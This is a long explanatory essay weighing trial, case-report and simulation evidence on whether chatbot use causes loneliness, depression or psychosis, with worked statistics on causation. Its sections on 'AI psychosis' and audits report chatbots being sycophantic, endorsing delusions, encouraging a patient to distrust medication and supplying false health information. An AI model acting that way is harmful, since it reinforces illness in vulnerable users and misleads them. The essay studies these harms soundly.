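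The evidence for this is weaker than for the trial's other results. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but participants were not randomly assigned between them, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. The published figures also seem to contain a mistake, because the confidence interval printed beside the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, and 0.09 should be near the middle.

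Even if the figures are right, it is unclear why arguing about policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Perhaps a paid daily routine is good for people. People who discussed their emotions had the same routine but did no better than people who had a single session, so if the routine does help, the emotional conversations may have cancelled its benefit. If they did, they would be harmful to someone who has them at home without the paid routine.

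### A month of personal conversations in France

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by having half of their participants carry on as usual, including any existing AI use. They asked the other half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 French adults took part.

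The people asked to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also reported more depressed mood and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, though they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. Their enjoyment was evidently a poor guide to how the month of chatting affected them, as was the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots for the British participants.

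The data on dinners are the best evidence so far that chatbots can displace human company. A solitary temperament can't explain the difference, as it could in the surveys of Character.AI users, because solitary people were equally likely to be in either group. It is still unclear whether the conversations used up evenings that people would have spent in company, or whether people felt worse first and then avoided company.

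Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that he imagines an AI conversation sometimes reinforcing a grievance or prolonging rumination, so that the person is slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. The researchers designed the trial so that they would never see the conversations, which protected people's privacy but means they cannot check this idea.

#### How much worse

A large trial can detect differences too small for anyone to notice. Researchers preregistered one such trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). They planned to recruit 10,000 people and expected a fifth to drop out. They calculated that the remaining 8,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The final sample was larger still. A statistically significant result in a trial of this size is good evidence that the effect isn't zero, but very little evidence that it is big.

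The main loneliness scale has three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, and scores run from 3 to 9. If the standard deviation were, say, 2 points, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would be 0.12 points. That is equivalent to about one person in eight changing one answer from "some of the time" to "often" and nobody else changing.

"Depressive affect" is also a much milder outcome than Denise's diagnosis. For the registered measure, people reported on feeling depressed the day before. Many people feel depressed some days without having a depressive illness, and a month with slightly more of those days may or may not lead to one.

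In the French trial, the chatbot group had to talk about their personal lives every day, while the comparison group had no new task. Thinking about one's troubles for a month might lower people's mood even without a chatbot. The Canadian trial that UBC describes fits this explanation, since students who used a chatbot and students who kept a journal ended up about equally lonely. Someone deciding whether to start daily personal conversations with a chatbot can rely on the French comparison whether or not this explanation is right. But a comparison group that dwelt on personal matters in another way would have helped show what it is about chatbots that does harm.

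### Being asked to chat and chatting

Some people in the French chatbot group will have skipped days or never started, and some in the comparison group will have had personal conversations with AI anyway. Comparing only the people who followed their instructions would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed, because people who persist for 28 days probably have steadier lives, or more empty evenings, than people who give up after three.

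Researchers therefore usually compare everyone in one assigned group with everyone in the other, whatever they actually did. The result, called the intention-to-treat effect, measures the effect of asking people to chat or offering them an app, which is what a health service needs to know before it recommends either. But it usually understates the effect of chatting on people who take up the offer, because it averages them with people whose behaviour did not change.

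A hypothetical trial shows how to correct for this. Of every 100 people asked to chat, 60 do. In the comparison group, 20 of every 100 chat without being asked. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 20 of every 100 people in the first group would have chatted anyway. Another 40 chat only because they were asked, and the remaining 40 don't chat in either case.

Now suppose that the first group ends up 0.04 standard deviations lonelier on average. The request changed the behaviour of only 40 people in 100, so all of the extra loneliness must come from them:

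0.04 = 0.4 × (average effect on those 40)

average effect on those 40 = 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10.

In general, the effect on people who comply is the difference in outcome divided by the difference in uptake. The division is easy, but the answer is right only under certain assumptions:

- The request affects loneliness only by making people chat. If keeping a daily record makes people think about how alone they are, some of the 0.04 comes from the record, and the calculation wrongly attributes it to chatting.
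- Nobody does the opposite of what they are asked. A man who would have chatted, but refuses because a researcher told him to, breaks the sum.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else. If a wife in the chatbot group ignores her husband in the comparison group, he may become lonelier too, and the trial will underestimate the harm.
- The uptake figures are accurate. If people exaggerate how often they chatted, so that the true difference in uptake is 0.25 and not 0.4, the effect is 0.16.

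The French trial relied on participants' own counts of the days they chatted, so the last of these matters there. Counting days also complicates the division, because someone who goes from three days a month to 20 can't be classed simply as a user or a non-user. If the request added ten days of chatting on average, dividing 0.04 by ten gives 0.004 standard deviations per day, but that figure is meaningful only if each additional day does about the same harm.

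The 20 people who chat without being asked do not contribute to either estimate. If chatbots make them severely depressed, they will be severely depressed in both groups, because they chat in both, and the difference between the groups will not include that harm. Denise is one of these people, since nobody had to ask her to start. This kind of trial measures the effect of chatbots on people who would not otherwise have used one in that way, while the worry about heavy users is about people who already do.

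### Six months with a purpose-built app

A much longer trial, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), found a clear benefit from Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI conversational agent with a mood diary and guided exercises. The agent draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that lift their mood.

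One trial used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with low or middle incomes and at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Half of the 1,964 participants got the app immediately, and the other half waited six months.

Over the six months, the mental health of the women offered the app was 0.29 standard deviations better than that of the women who waited. About 50% of those offered the app had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those who waited. The women offered the app also felt about 0.2 standard deviations less isolated. They were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, so the fear that an app would keep people from therapy proved wrong in this trial.

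All these figures are intention-to-treat effects. Angelucci and colleagues estimate them with an equation that, in simplified form, is

Y = α + βT + δY₀ + error,

where Y is a woman's outcome, Y₀ is her score on the same measure at the start, and T is 1 if she was offered the app and 0 if she had to wait. The intention-to-treat effect is β. Random assignment has already made the groups comparable, so the starting score is there mainly to reduce noise. Because 87% of the women offered the app downloaded it, the effect on women who complied is only slightly larger, at roughly 0.29 / 0.87 = 0.33.

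In the first week, 82% of the women offered the app used it, but only 36% did in the eighth week and 10% in the 26th. Average use over the six months was about four hours. Yet most of the benefit lasted, apparently because women kept up the habits the app recommended, such as sleep routines, breathing exercises and setting boundaries with other people.

Angelucci and colleagues also used random assignment to test the effect of the amount of use, which the ChatGPT trial did not. After three months, they randomly chose some of the women to keep full access for another three. This increased use by 39% but produced no additional benefit. However, most of the women had stopped opening the app by then, so the test compared only a small difference in use.

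At six months, 82% of participants were still answering the main surveys, with no sign of a difference between the groups, so drop-out was not a serious problem there. It was more of a problem in the weekly messages about mood, where non-response was nine percentage points higher in the app group. If unhappy app users were the ones who stopped replying, the app would look better than it was.

Angelucci and colleagues dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds. If 82 of 100 women in the waiting group reply and 73 of 100 in the app group do, the method discards nine replies from the waiting group to make the response rates equal. It first discards the nine happiest and then, in a separate calculation, the nine saddest. The two results give the highest and lowest plausible effects of the app, provided that being offered the app never leads anyone to reply who otherwise wouldn't have.

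This trial doesn't show that companion chatbots are good for people. Mindsurf's agent directs people to exercises they can do without it. The company restricts it to mental health, has professionals review a sample of its conversations and runs a separate system to detect acute distress. A chatbot that plays a user's boyfriend for three hours a night is a different exposure, even if it runs on a similar language model.

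### Why the results differ

Differences in the trials' sizes explain some of the apparent disagreement. If a trial divides N people into two equal groups, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 5.6/√N standard deviations. For the 8,000 people the French researchers expected to keep in their trial, this gives 0.06, which matches their own calculation.

| Comparison | People | Effect it would probably detect |
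|---|---|---|
| Replika against word games (Guingrich and Graziano) | 183 | 0.41 |
| One topic against another with ChatGPT | about 650 | 0.22 |
| Emotional against political conversation (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,820 | 0.13 |
| Mindsurf against waiting (Angelucci and colleagues) | 1,964 | 0.13 |
| Daily personal conversations against carrying on as usual (Fréget and colleagues) | 12,365 | 0.05 |

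These figures are conservative because trials can detect smaller effects when they adjust for people's starting scores. The British trial could probably detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, judging by the width of its confidence intervals. Even so, if a month of personal conversation with a chatbot worsened everyone's mood or loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, the word-game trial and the ChatGPT trial would most likely have missed it, so their null results are compatible with the harm found in France.

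The Mexican women got better and the French participants got worse, but the two trials used different systems and gave people different instructions. The French participants had to have a personal conversation every day, while the Mexican women could open the app when they wanted, and most stopped using it within two months. The size of the trials can't explain the opposite results, and neither can the comparison groups, since both more or less carried on as usual.

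The participants also differed. The women in Mexico were distressed and had responded to an advertisement about emotional well-being, so they had more room to improve and probably more interest in trying. Because the two trials differed in system, instructions and participants, nobody can tell from them how much each contributed. A trial could isolate the effect of the system by giving some distressed women Mindsurf and others a general-purpose chatbot, and leaving both groups equally free to use it or not.

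The British trial found that a chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference to health, but that conversation about personal matters was slightly worse for people than conversation about policy. The French result is consistent with this, since that trial tested personal conversation and found it slightly or moderately harmful. The effect is not established, because the ChatGPT trial found no effect of topic and the British result only just reached significance. But daily emotional conversation with a general-purpose chatbot is now a more plausible cause of harm than the chatbot's friendly manner.

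### People told to chat and people who seek it out

Before the British trial began, about 80 of its 2,028 participants (4%) were using AI every day for company or emotional support. The trial gave them, like everyone else, a research chatbot to use for five or ten minutes each weekday, possibly in addition to the AI they already used. It therefore provides little evidence about how their existing use was affecting them.

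The trials assigned the conversations, so they don't show whether the effect would be better or worse for people who seek out chatbots. Someone who chooses a chatbot may know that it calms her, and she can stop when it doesn't. A participant who has to fit in a personal conversation every day might resent it or miss dinner for it, in which case the French trial exaggerates the harm of ordinary use. But people also choose things that are bad for them, and an evening at home may harm a lonely person more than someone with plenty of friends.

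The people at greatest risk are also the least likely to take part. Before random assignment, Kirk and colleagues excluded anyone who failed checks of attention and engagement. This helps produce good data, but someone who has slept three hours a night for a week might well fail such a check. Participants could press a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, and they received educational material every week. A trial without such precautions would be hard to defend, but they make chatbot use in the trial safer than it is at home.

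Angelucci and colleagues recruited unwell people, some with severe symptoms. Their trial shows that researchers can study vulnerable people when there is good reason to expect a benefit. Assigning people with a history of psychosis to months of intense conversation with a romantic companion chatbot would be much harder to justify, and the strongest fears about chatbots concern people like them.

#### Weeks and years

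If Denise had joined a four-week trial in January, it would have ended in February, when she was still chatting for about twenty minutes after dinner. Her long nights with the chatbot and her depression came months later. Even a trial as long as the Mindsurf one would have ended in July, five months before her diagnosis.

Extrapolating from short trials would be little more than guessing. The British trial found a gap of 0.06 standard deviations after four weeks of emotional conversation. If the gap grew at a constant rate, it would reach 0.78 after a year, which would be a serious harm. If people got used to the conversations, or grew bored and stopped, the gap might stay at 0.06 or disappear. The trial measured emotional health only at the start and the end, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

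#### What an average can hide

An effect of 0.06 standard deviations can matter across a large population, though it is probably too small to matter for one person if it really is 0.06 for everyone. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and the worst 10% count as depressed. If everyone's score gets worse by 0.06 standard deviations, the share above the same threshold rises to about 11.1%. In a million users, that is around 11,000 more people with depression.

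The same average could come from severe harm to a few people. If 6% of users got worse by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change, the average would again be 0.06. Some users could also be harmed even when the average is zero. If 2% got worse by a full standard deviation and the other 98% improved by 0.02, the harm and the benefit would cancel almost exactly.

Researchers can look for this by checking the worst outcomes as well as the average. Angelucci and colleagues did so and found that severe depression was 27% less common among women offered the app. That is reassuring, because the rate would have risen if the app had made many women severely depressed without helping others out of it. But the app could still have made some women severely depressed while sparing a larger number.

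## When vulnerability and the chatbot are both causes

If chatbots are dangerous mainly to people who are already vulnerable, we would expect a small average effect that hides severe harm to a few people. But people who debate these cases often ask whether the chatbot or the vulnerability caused the harm, as if evidence for one were evidence against the other.

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use a light switch to show why it is a mistake to credit an effect to only one of its causes. People say that the switch turned on the light, although the light also needed power, sound wiring and a working bulb. They credit the switch because it is usually the last thing to change. Similarly, if Denise had been lonely long before she started using a chatbot, her sister would notice the chatbot because it was the more recent cause.

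Rothman and Greenland define a cause of an illness as something that came before it and without which the illness would not have happened, or would have happened later. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, none of them unnecessary, that together inevitably produce the illness. Each condition is a component cause. Rothman introduced this model in 1976, according to *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes.

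Suppose Denise's depression needed four things: her loneliness, the long nights with the chatbot, her father's illness and an inherited tendency to depression. If any one had been missing, she would have stayed well that winter, so each is fully a cause. *The causal pie model* makes the same point about a household light that depends on five things. Each is 100% responsible for the light, for a total of "500% causality".

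A chatbot can be a cause in this sense even if most of its users stay well and most depressed people have never used one. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the model to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who described such a cause as a necessary part of one of several possible combinations, each sufficient to produce the effect.

Component causes also don't have to act at the same time. In one of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury leaves someone unsteady, and years later he slips on an icy path and breaks his hip. Both the injury and the ice caused the fracture. In the same way, a chatbot may have harmed someone even if she was vulnerable long before she used it.

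### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The table gives invented rates of a serious mental illness, in new cases per 10,000 people per year. In this example, all the differences are causal, with no confounding.

| | No chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 2 | 3 |
| Vulnerable | 20 | 60 |

Among vulnerable heavy users there are 60 cases. Without the chatbot there would have been 20, so 40 of the 60, or 67%, are excess cases due to the chatbot. Without the vulnerability there would have been three, so 57 of the 60, or 95%, are excess cases due to the vulnerability. The two shares add up to 162%.

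They overlap because some cases depend on both causes. The 60 cases break down as follows:

- 2 would occur with neither cause.
- 1 is what the chatbot adds by itself.
- 18 is what the vulnerability adds by itself.
- 39 are left over, and appear only when the two causes occur together.

The 39 count towards both shares, since 1 + 39 = 40 and 18 + 39 = 57. We can calculate them directly with the interaction contrast, which VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write as

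p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 60 − 20 − 3 + 2 = 39.

Here p₁₁ is the risk with both causes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the risks with only one, and p₀₀ is the risk with neither. We add the 2 back at the end because the 20 and the 3 both include it. A result above zero means the two causes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

At least 37 of the 60 people needed both causes to fall ill, meaning they would have stayed well if either had been absent. This is because at most 20 would have fallen ill with the vulnerability alone, and at most three with the chatbot alone. The minimum of 37 holds even if chatbots protect some people. If neither cause ever protects anyone, the number is 39 or 40.

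Rothman and Greenland describe a proposal in a 1970s paper that up to 40% of cancer was due to people's jobs. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. But smoking and asbestos can both contribute to the same tumour, so the shares of cancer due to different causes overlap and can add up to more than 100%. People make the same error when they argue that chatbots can account for little of the harm because most of those harmed had a psychiatric history.

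The illness in the table also cannot be sensibly divided into portions due to vulnerability and to chatbot use, so 95% being more than 67% does not make vulnerability the main cause. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with chickens. Some strains develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, will think it comes from the diet. Each has correctly described his own flock, but there is no sensible way to say what portion of the yellow is genetic.

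A psychiatrist whose patients are all vulnerable could see that the heavy chatbot users do worse and blame the chatbot, while a company whose customers all use the chatbot could see that the vulnerable ones do worse and blame the vulnerability. For prevention, it matters more which cause someone can change. Nobody can remove an inherited tendency to psychosis, but a company can change its chatbot.

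How dangerous a chatbot appears also depends on who uses it. If 5% of heavy users are vulnerable, the chatbot in the table causes about three extra cases per 10,000 users each year. If half are vulnerable, it causes about 20, even though the chatbot and its effect on each person are the same. If a trial excluded everyone vulnerable, there would be only one extra case per 10,000 to find, which none of the trials described above could have detected.

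#### Why ratios can mislead

Suppose the rate for vulnerable heavy users were 30 instead of 60. Heavy use would then multiply the risk by 1.5 in both groups, and a researcher using only ratios would report no interaction. But the chatbot would still cause ten extra cases per 10,000 vulnerable people, compared with one per 10,000 others.

VanderWeele and Knol give the example of factor V Leiden, a mutation that raises the risk of blood clots in the veins about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in women with and without the mutation. Because carriers start from a higher risk, the pill adds far more risk for them than for other women. A carrier who looked only at the ratios might wrongly conclude that her mutation is irrelevant to whether she should take the pill. VanderWeele and Knol therefore recommend checking for interaction in the number of extra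 cases, as the contrast above does, as well as in ratios. A company that could afford extra safeguards for only some users would need the number of extra cases to decide which users to protect.

### Starting an illness, hastening it or giving it a theme

Yearly rates show only who falls ill. A chatbot could affect a vulnerable person's illness in at least five ways, and a long enough study could in principle distinguish all of them.

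| What the chatbot does | What happens, compared with similar people who don't use it |
|---|---|
| Starts an illness | More people fall ill, even after many years |
| Brings it forward | The same people fall ill in the end, but earlier |
| Worsens it | The same people fall ill at the same age, with more severe symptoms |
| Prolongs it | The symptoms are no more severe at their worst, but recovery takes longer |
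| Only supplies its theme | Nothing changes except what the delusions are about |

**Starting or hastening.** Imagine that 10,000 vulnerable people use a chatbot heavily for one year and then stop, and that 60 of them fall ill that year instead of 20. If the chatbot started 40 illnesses that would otherwise never have occurred, and the rate then returns to 20 a year, there will be 240 cases after ten years instead of 200. If it brought forward 40 illnesses that were due later in the decade, there will still be 200, because the later years will have fewer. A one-year study would find 40 extra cases either way. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so nobody has ten years of data.

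Bringing an illness forward is still a harm, and it counts as causing the illness under Rothman and Greenland's definition. Someone who becomes psychotic at 19 instead of 26 may lose her education as well as seven healthy years. Yearly counts can miss this harm, because the total does not change if a chatbot brings an illness forward from November to March of the same year. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a related distinction between excess cases, which would not otherwise have occurred in the period, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some part. The 67% in the example covers only excess cases, so the chatbot may have played a part in a larger share.

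To tell whether heavy chatbot use started a person's symptoms or worsened existing ones, researchers need a record of symptoms from before the heavy use began. A man who has mild paranoid ideas in March and a diagnosis in June will look like a new case if the study records only diagnoses. Heavy use can also be an early symptom, as it was for Marcus, so researchers can't answer the question from a chat log alone.

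Regular ratings of symptoms would show whether chatbot users get more severely ill or just take longer to recover. Doctors could also run an experiment, randomly choosing some patients who are already ill and helping them cut down on chatbot use. If those patients recovered sooner than the others, continued use was prolonging the illness, though the experiment would not show how the illness began.

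If a chatbot supplies only the theme of a delusion, patients who cut down on using it should recover no faster than those who don't. Across a country, delusions about AI should replace delusions about satellites or the internet, without any rise in the total number of people with delusions. A rise would be evidence that chatbots contribute more than the theme, provided that doctors had not become better at spotting cases.

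That proviso matters because families may find alarming chat logs and take someone to a doctor early, which would make chatbots seem to cause illnesses that they had only revealed. Rothman and Greenland describe how epidemiologists dealt with a similar explanation for the link between oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Sceptics proposed that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors, who then found existing cancers. If so, the extra cancers should have been concentrated among women who had only recently started oestrogen. But long-term users had the same increase in risk, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. For chatbots, early detection should mostly add mild cases, so an increase in severe ones would count against this explanation.

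### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that appear or get worse during intensive chatbot use. The dispute is whether chatbots help cause the illness or only supply the content of the delusions.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, argue that chatbots may help to build delusions. They propose that three features combine in an "amplification spiral":

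- The chatbot picks up the user's vocabulary and style, which probably makes its replies easier to trust.
- It produces endless new material that fits the user's own history and ideas, as when ChatGPT reportedly found references to a man's mother and to intelligence agencies in a restaurant receipt.
- It is sycophantic, meaning that it endorses what the user says without testing it against reality.

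A friend who heard the same ideas every night would eventually argue, get bored or go to bed.

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, add an explanation of why only some users would be affected. In the 1977 stress-vulnerability model of psychosis, people become ill when stress exceeds what their vulnerability allows them to cope with. A chatbot that is available all night may add stress by keeping someone awake, and may also replace the people who would have contradicted them. Hudon and Stip make no causal claim, but propose testing whether hours of use, or use at night, do more harm to people with a history of trauma, poor sleep or unusual beliefs. The interaction contrast would be one way to measure that difference.

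The best direct evidence that Augustin and colleagues cite is an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations also tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. The logs therefore contain the elements of a spiral, but they might look much the same if these people were already ill and the chatbot went along with their delusions without worsening them.

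The opposing view is that chatbots are the latest theme of an old illness. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that people with psychosis have built the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century, including radio, television, satellites and the internet. People look for an explanation when they have experiences they don't understand, and a machine that talks is an obvious candidate. Anxiety, depression and irritability also tend to appear two to four weeks before the delusions, so someone might well turn to a chatbot for comfort just before an episode that was already on its way.

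OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than half a million people. This number alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms, because a product with that many users will have many with psychosis, whatever effect it has on them. To learn anything about causes, we would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use it.

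A radio never replied to anyone who thought it was sending him messages, whereas a chatbot may tell him he is right. This objection to the theme view is a good reason to suspect that chatbots are worse, but it isn't evidence that they are, because the delusion might have grown just as fast without the encouragement. If the illness would have come anyway, the chatbot didn't start it, but it may still have affected how the illness progressed. Both sides could therefore be right about the same psychotic patient, since a chatbot that encourages him to distrust his medication, as one reportedly did, could prolong an illness it had no part in starting.

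#### What the case reports can support

Clinicians have begun to sort cases by the chatbot's role. Augustin and colleagues summarise a typology by Flathers and colleagues in which a chatbot can be a catalyst (new symptoms in a healthy person), an amplifier (worse symptoms in someone already ill), a coauthor of harmful narratives or the object of a delusion. The typology has no separate category for an illness that would have developed anyway but that the chatbot brings on sooner. In a case report, such an illness would look the same as one the chatbot had started.

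Tong and colleagues think the reported cases are probably a mixture. Some may be ordinary psychotic illnesses with AI as the theme, and some may be psychoses that AI-related stress set off in vulnerable people. Others may be mania with AI-themed content, or strong beliefs that a chatbot reinforced in people who were never psychotic. Tong and colleagues say these can't be reliably distinguished using existing reports, and that "induced" in their term "AI-induced psychosis" is not a causal claim.

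There is also little research on the question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, but only seven were about AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested how chatbots replied to written messages.

Larger case totals can be hard to interpret. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes 35 cases in which chatbot use came before new or worse symptoms. But the "cases" in its table are publications, including opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of 36 media stories. One of the single-patient reports concerns a man who became paranoid after poisoning himself with sodium bromide, which he had taken as a salt substitute because of false information from a chatbot. The chatbot may well have caused his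 psychosis, but not by agreeing with a delusion. The total of 35 therefore can't be read as the number of patients or of similar events.

The most systematic clinical data come from Denmark, where researchers searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients with apparently harmful chatbot use, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* cites this study as a sign that the pattern now appears in research data as well as in anecdotes. But these people were already psychiatric patients, so the study is better suited to finding illnesses that chatbots worsened than ones they started. It also had no systematic record of how much the patients used chatbots, and doctors are more likely to note chatbot use that seemed harmful than use that made no difference.

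Many reports also describe other possible causes, such as sleepless nights, stimulants or cannabis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* names two possible causes in its title, drugs and a chatbot. If causes can act together, the drugs don't rule out the chatbot as a cause, but they make its contribution harder to see, because nobody knows what the drugs would have done alone.

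Evidence shows that chatbots sometimes endorse delusions, and this plausibly worsens or prolongs some people's illnesses. The evidence is much weaker on whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would never otherwise have had it.

### Running the same conversation twice

Researchers can run a simulated conversation twice from the same point, which they can't do with a year of Denise's life. One language model plays the user and another is the chatbot under test. The researchers keep the simulated user's instructions the same and change the chatbot, or change a single message and see what follows. They decide which chatbot each user gets and how unwell the user is at the start, so self-selection and reverse causation can't explain the results.

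In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky or becoming close to the chatbot. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model rated how concerning each chatbot reply was, from 1 to 10.

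The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply when the user had mania or psychosis. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received less concerning replies. How concerning the replies were also depended on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Companies have since released newer models than the nine tested.

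Weilnhammer and colleagues use the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a pattern in which replies that would be kind or harmless to most people reinforce a user's particular problem. For example, reassurance may help someone who is nervous about an exam but strengthen the compulsions of someone who seeks it fifty times a day.

To test whether single messages kept these loops going, the researchers found the first reply rated 7 or higher in a conversation. They then ran two experiments using 482 branched conversations.

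- They rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make it calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning than one generated from the original message.
- They left the user's message alone and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. They then let the conversation continue, and compared it with a continuation from the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning, and a difference remained over five further turns.

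The experiment on the chatbot's own reply is more informative about loops, because it shows that a bad reply makes later bad replies more likely. The lasting difference was modest (a coefficient of −0.41, apparently in points on the ten-point scale). There was no significant sign that it faded within the five turns, but five turns is short compared with months of use. The rating model's input also included the earlier part of each conversation, including the safer reply, which may have made its ratings of what came next more lenient.

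The ratings are also an imprecise measure of danger. When 27 clinicians rated some of the exchanges, their ratings correlated slightly better with the model's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41). The model was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, but clinicians agreed only moderately about which replies were concerning. Matthew Nour, a senior member of the team, works for Microsoft, which funded the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft also makes a rival chatbot, Copilot, which was not among the nine.

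The simulated users also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, and a conversation could end as soon as they succeeded. The results therefore don't show how often real users receive such replies. The researchers tested the underlying models without the consumer products' memory, filters and other features, which could make real conversations safer or more dangerous.

Even a perfect simulation of this kind would show only what the system contributes to a conversation. The simulated user with mania can't lose sleep, avoid family or become ill. A real user might ignore a reply rated 9, or spend a week thinking about one rated 3. Simulations can help a company find out which of its models gives vulnerable users worse replies, but the 20 and the 60 in the table of yearly cases have to come from studies that follow real people.

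## From population findings to one person's case

Suppose good long-term studies showed beyond doubt that heavy chatbot use makes depression more common. Denise's sister still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had caused Denise's depression. The studies would have established general causation, meaning that an exposure can cause a kind of harm in a population. Denise's sister is claiming individual causation, meaning that the exposure caused the harm in a particular person.

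Showing that chatbot use can cause depression doesn't establish that it caused a particular person's depression, because people also become depressed without chatbots. Even a perfect study would measure only the average effect, so it couldn't identify which users the chatbot harmed.

Inferences from one person's case to a population are also weak. One proven case would show that a chatbot can cause depression, but not how often this happens or whether the same chatbot prevents depression in ten other people. A single case is also hard to prove without knowing what can cause the illness. If a man falls ill an hour after eating a wild mushroom, we blame the mushroom partly because we already know that some mushrooms are poisonous. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots can cause depression.

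### The probability of causation

The usual way to apply a population finding to one person is to ask what share of the ill users are ill because of the exposure. If RR is the risk among users divided by the risk the same people would have had without the chatbot, then

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

| Risk ratio | Cases among users, for every 100 there would have been | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
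|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

If chatbot users become ill at 1.5 times the rate of non-users, 50 of every 150 cases among users are extra, so an ill user picked at random has a one in three chance of being one of them.

A ratio of 2 matters in law because civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court held that families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk. Other courts have accepted smaller ratios when there was good evidence about the individual.

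The average effects in chatbot trials are far below that threshold. In the earlier calculation, making everyone's mood worse by 0.06 standard deviations raised the share of people with depression from 10% to 11.1%. That is a risk ratio of 1.11, so for a depressed participant about whom we knew nothing else, the probability of causation would be 10%. But that figure assumes the effect is the same for everyone, and it applies to a month of conversations that researchers assigned. We have no trustworthy risk ratio for people who choose to talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

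The formula is exact only if there is no confounding and the chatbot never prevents the harm. In the invented population where lonely people were drawn to a harmless chatbot, heavy users were 2.35 times as likely to be depressed. From that ratio, the formula gives a 57% probability that the chatbot caused a heavy user's depression, but the true probability is zero.

The formula errs in the other direction, giving too low a probability, if the chatbot also prevents some cases. In the first example of 100 people like Denise, with 30 cases among users and 20 without the chatbot, it gives 33%. But if the chatbot harmed 20 people and protected 10 others, it caused 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%. It could even have caused all 30 and prevented all 20 of the others. Without confounding, the formula gives the lowest possible probability that the chatbot caused a given case, so a low result doesn't rule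 out the chatbot as the likely cause.

The formula can also mislead when the harm would have come later anyway. If the chatbot only brings illnesses forward within the same year, the yearly total doesn't change, so the ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero. If it brings forward illnesses that were due in later years, a one-year study might find a ratio of 3, for which the formula gives 67%. That would be the chance that an ill user would have stayed well that year without the chatbot, but people could easily mistake it for the chance that she would never have fallen ill.

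#### Which group the person belongs to

The probability of causation also depends on whom we compare the person with. In the invented table comparing vulnerable people with others, heavy use raised the yearly number of cases per 10,000 from 20 to 60 among vulnerable people and from 2 to 3 among everyone else. The probability is therefore 67% for a vulnerable heavy user and 33% for any other heavy user. In this example, learning that an ill user had a psychiatric history would make it more likely that the chatbot was a cause.

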